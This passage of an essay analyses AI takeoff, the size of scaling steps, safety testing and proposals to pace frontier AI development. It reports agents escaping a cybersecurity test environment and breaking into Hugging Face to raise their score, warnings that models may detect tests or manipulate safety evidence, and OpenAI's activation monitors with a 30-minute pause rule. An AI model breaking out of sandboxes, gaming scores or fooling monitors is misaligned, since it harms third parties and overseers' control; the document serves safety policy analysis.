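The two accounts may be compatible. If the 12% of code changes that needed no human involvement corresponded to 12% of research tasks, Davidson's formula would give a speed-up of 14% to 47%. The lower figure would be hard to detect in an index of capabilities, especially if new ideas were also getting harder to find. But code changes are a rough guide to research, and a measured trend is better evidence than a general remark in an interview. DeepMind's finding is evidence against a large acceleration so far, but it is weak evidence about Forethought's forecast, which concerns AI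 that does all of the research.

### Models the public does not see

Customers can see a jump in capability even when the developer has taken several small steps. Similarly, Christiano said in 2021 that AI would become more useful smoothly, but that arbitrary decisions about when to release it would determine the size of the steps.

Anthropic made such a decision in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix security flaws. Anthropic published test results for the model, but most customers could not use it, so they missed a step in capability that the company and its partners experienced.

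The writer Gwern Branwen argued in January 2025 that developers might have a commercial reason to keep their best models private. A developer can train its next model on the correct solutions that a reasoning model writes. Gwern thought much of the value of a model such as OpenAI's o1 lay in producing this training data, and was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released the strongest version of o1. A developer could instead sell small, cheap models trained to imitate a large private one. Gwern believed that Anthropic had done this with a large Claude model it never released.

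If Gwern is right, a company may keep intermediate models private even though it could sell them. It can earn money from small models while developing a series of larger, better ones in private. But it gives up revenue from the larger ones, and a rival might sell something comparable first. Keeping a model private makes more sense when chips are scarce and when the model speeds up research enough to be worth more than the lost sales.

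*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how this could lead to a takeoff. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a public model, Agent-0, with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025 and builds data centres that can support training runs of 10^28 FLOP. It uses the next model, Agent-1, to make algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 it keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because the model is dangerous and partly to concentrate on research. Agent-3 follows in March, but the public gets only a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July. By September, the company makes algorithmic progress about 50 times faster with Agent-4 than it would with human researchers alone.

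In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain improves its models step by step, without ever making a thousandfold jump in training compute. Most of the later gains come from better algorithms that the models themselves discover. Outsiders still see a large jump in capability, because they never use Agent-2 and get Agent-3 only in a reduced form.

Actual training runs have grown more slowly than in the scenario. Astra came close to Agent-0's 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, almost a year later than Agent-0. DeepMind's report also gives no sign of the 50% speed-up that OpenBrain gets from Agent-1 in early 2026, though other companies may have had different results.

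## What the size of the steps means for safety testing and regulation

A developer that scales up in tenfold steps can study each finished model before training the next, while one that makes a single large jump can learn only from its old model and from the new one as it trains.

### Learning from the models in between

If an intermediate model cheats on its tasks or helps users with cyberattacks, the developer can work on the problem before it trains a model ten times larger. The 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which tries to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, adds that governments mostly regulate technology that already exists and that people need time to adapt to it.

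OpenAI got a warning of this kind in July 2026. Agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a better score. The damage was small, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that more capable agents with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI responded partly by taking a smaller step. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to test its safeguards and collect more evidence about how the models behave.

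A slightly weaker model can also help check a stronger one, as Cotra suggested. At OpenAI, simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers.

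A developer can use its previous flagship to monitor a stronger model only if the flagship can understand what the stronger model is doing. After a thousandfold jump, it might not be able to, and the developer would have to trust the new model to monitor itself.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* covers a blog post from early 2025 in which OpenAI said it no longer thought of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single breakthrough. The company now expected steady improvement and planned to learn about safety from the systems it already had in use. The Decoder pointed out that this also suited OpenAI's business.

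The post described OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 as "outsized caution" that came from the old view. OpenAI first released only a smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the staged release was already an example of the gradual approach, and that many safety experts had thought it sensible given what people knew at the time.

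Brundage's reading fits the compute figures well. GPT-2 took about 100 times as much compute as GPT-1, which was a large jump in training, and OpenAI then released it to the public in smaller steps. The disagreement affects what a developer should do after its next large step. If holding GPT-2 back was a mistake, a developer should have strong evidence of danger before withholding a model, but if it was a reasonable precaution, uncertainty after a large step may be reason enough.

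### Why good results at each step may not be enough

A weak model may behave well only because it can't do much harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, says that when sabotage by AI first becomes plausible, a developer's argument that its models are safe may rest largely on what they can't do. That argument fails as soon as a larger model can do those things. Anthropic also warns that later models may be able to detect tests or manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

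Small risks also add up. If each of three tenfold steps has a 3% chance of ending in disaster, the chance over all three is almost 9%. Taking steps is then safer than one large jump only if the jump is riskier than that. Which is safer depends on how much the developer learns along the way and whether it acts on what it learns. A long run of harmless models could also make people less careful.

Even with evidence from each step, it can be hard to tell whether a model is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

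Selling each model also pays for the next, so gradual commercial releases can speed up scaling. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that a leading company can raise safety standards across the industry but also speeds up the field. A company that sold nothing before its final system, as Safe Superintelligence planned, would speed up the field less.

Competition also makes it harder to act on bad results. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic similarly argues in its policy that if one company pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore limits its promise to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument.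 The promise applies only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, though it says it might pause in other cases too.

These objections show that steps aren't sufficient, but a developer that jumps has even less evidence and would face the same competitors. The events of August 2026 are a fair test of how much difference the evidence makes. OpenAI paused part of its development over safety, which it had never done before, according to Fortune (2026). But it released Astra less than a month after announcing that it couldn't rule out critical capabilities. A few days later, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

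### Hurrying now to go slowly later

Altman wrote in 2023 that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. The essay on short timelines explains the reasoning, though neither of its two writers fully accepted the conclusion.

It argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. The leading developers were few, all Western and mostly concerned about safety, so they might be able to coordinate. The compute overhang was also small. A month of safety research is worth more near AGI than earlier, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems. A leading developer might therefore make the world safer by scaling up quickly while models are still weak.

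Amodei's view of the same period gives this some support. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the risks of agency and deception from models that were capable of neither. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

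One commenter on the essay guessed that a six-month pause now would mean losing about three months during takeoff, since chips would keep improving during the pause. By that guess, pausing is a bad trade if a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Another commenter thought a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much.

Other readers were less convinced. One replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can make AGI come sooner, but if takeoff is fast anyway, they have only lost time to prepare.

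A third commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. In a world where takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies accelerate and 1% if they don't. In a world where overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, it is 50% if they accelerate and 5% if they don't. If both worlds are equally likely, the overall chance is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. But nearly all of that difference comes from the commenter's guess that acceleration would raise survival from 5% to 50% in the second world, and there is no evidence for that guess.

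Some of the essay's premises have weakened since 2023. Chinese developers are now only months behind, which makes coordination among a few Western companies look harder than it did then. The argument also requires companies to slow down once their models become dangerous, but so far they have done so for only weeks at a time.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, came close to a rule about step size. It required the company to test a model for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including increases during a training run.

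Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute as it did for its last model, with no change in its algorithms. A rule that requires a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute would require tests at 4, 16 and 64 times the old model's compute, and a developer that tests only finished models would skip all three. But at recent growth rates, a hundredfold increase in compute takes about 34 months. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would improve about 22-fold in that time. Effective compute would then grow about 2,200-fold, and the developer would skip five tests.

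If it tests the unfinished model instead, most of the tests come very early. The table assumes a nine-month run at constant speed.

| Effective compute compared with the old model | Time into the run, same algorithms | Time into the run, algorithms 22 times better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4× | 11 days | 12 hours |
| 16× | 43 days | 2 days |
| 64× | 173 days | 8 days |
| 256× | Not reached | 31 days |
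| 1,024× | Not reached | 4 months |

Tests on an unfinished model also reveal less. It hasn't had most of its post-training, so it may seem less capable than a finished model trained with the same amount of compute.

Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of a dangerous level, so that it could keep training during the tests. If algorithms don't change, a nine-month run that uses ten times the old model's compute takes 54 days to go from four to six times that compute. A run of the same length that uses a hundred times the compute takes only five days. A developer making the larger jump would probably have to stop the run to finish its tests.

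The rule proved hard to follow even with ordinary steps. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that one round of tests had been three days late, and extended the three-month interval to six months so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it said current techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It kept the fourfold trigger until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped it.

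Under the current version, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. No particular increase in compute triggers a report or an analysis.

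At the recent growth rate of 15-fold a year, effective compute quadruples about every six months, so the new schedule is at least as frequent as the old trigger. That would change if AI sped up research. Anthropic gives the example of progress doubling, so that effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If progress became ten times as fast as now, effective compute would quadruple every 19 days, and a report every three months would miss several steps. The rule based on effective compute would adjust automatically, if the company could still measure its progress and finish its tests in time.

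### Limits on growth and fixed thresholds

A government or an industry agreement could limit the size of the steps directly. Altman suggested in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the essay in which he favoured short timelines, that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. Later in 2023, he and OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested limiting how much capability grows each year instead.

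Compute is easier to measure, but a limit on its yearly growth doesn't necessarily limit the size of a step. If developers may increase compute tenfold a year and can save up unused growth, a company that trains nothing for three years can then make a thousandfold jump. A rule against large jumps would have to compare each run with the developer's previous model. A limit of tenfold a year would also not slow the industry, since the compute used to train the largest language models has been growing only about fivefold a year.

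Existing laws use fixed thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Both state measures require major developers to publish their policies for assessing and reducing risk (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

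These thresholds determine which developers have to follow the rules, but don't limit how fast they can scale up. A developer that went from 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP from one training run to the next would cross none of them. The thresholds can also fail to cover improvements that take little compute. GPT-5, for example, may have used too little to reach California's threshold.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

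In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wanted the option to slow down in case AI began improving itself faster than people could understand or control, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

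Critics objected that China wouldn't wait, that the signers could slow their own companies down, and that large companies might want rules to keep smaller rivals out. The prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes partly answers the second objection but makes the first more serious. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had settled what pacing would mean in practice.

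The White House has focused on checking models before release. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. By August, the administration was planning to vet such models before companies released them widely, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill to require approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

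A check before release can keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it comes after the training run. By then, a developer that has made a large jump has the model and may already be using it for its own research.

The draft SAFE AI Act would apply earlier. Hashim and colleagues report that it would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before the companies used them internally. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, before the draft. The outline includes emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety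 Legislation* (2026).

Inputs would presumably include training compute, so CAISI could forbid a thousandfold jump in compute. It could also limit capability growth from better algorithms. But the bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. At recent rates, the largest training runs would grow about elevenfold in those 18 months, and effective compute would grow nearly 60-fold.

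### If capability rises without larger runs

Rules based on raw compute would do little if most progress came from better algorithms or from AI doing AI research.

| Measure | Would it work if training runs stayed the same size? |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed FLOP threshold | Only for models already above it |
| Limit on growth in training compute | No |
| Test after each fourfold increase in effective compute | Yes, if the developer can measure its algorithmic progress |
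| Risk report every three to six months | Yes, but it could come too late |
| Test before public release | Yes, except for models the developer keeps private |
| Test before internal use | Yes |
| Waiting period before a model can help with AI research | Yes, and it would slow progress directly |

Parekh reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a wait of perhaps nine months. At the recent growth rate, effective compute increases by about 11% in 14 days, almost doubles in 90 days and grows nearly eightfold in nine months.

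Lifland and colleagues also proposed making companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training and experiments, whereas OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025. The rule would slow algorithmic progress as well as training, at least if that progress depends on chips for experiments. Companies would have to publish almost everything they produced with the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have less reason to use that compute for anything else.

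Another of their options is to limit risk itself, such as to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month for each company. This limit would apply however a model became more capable. But 1% a month comes to about 11% a year, and assessors would have to estimate the risk from the same ambiguous evidence that developers already struggle with.

Even the strictest of these rules might not provide enough time if they applied only to American companies. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thought a slowdown would probably need an international agreement.
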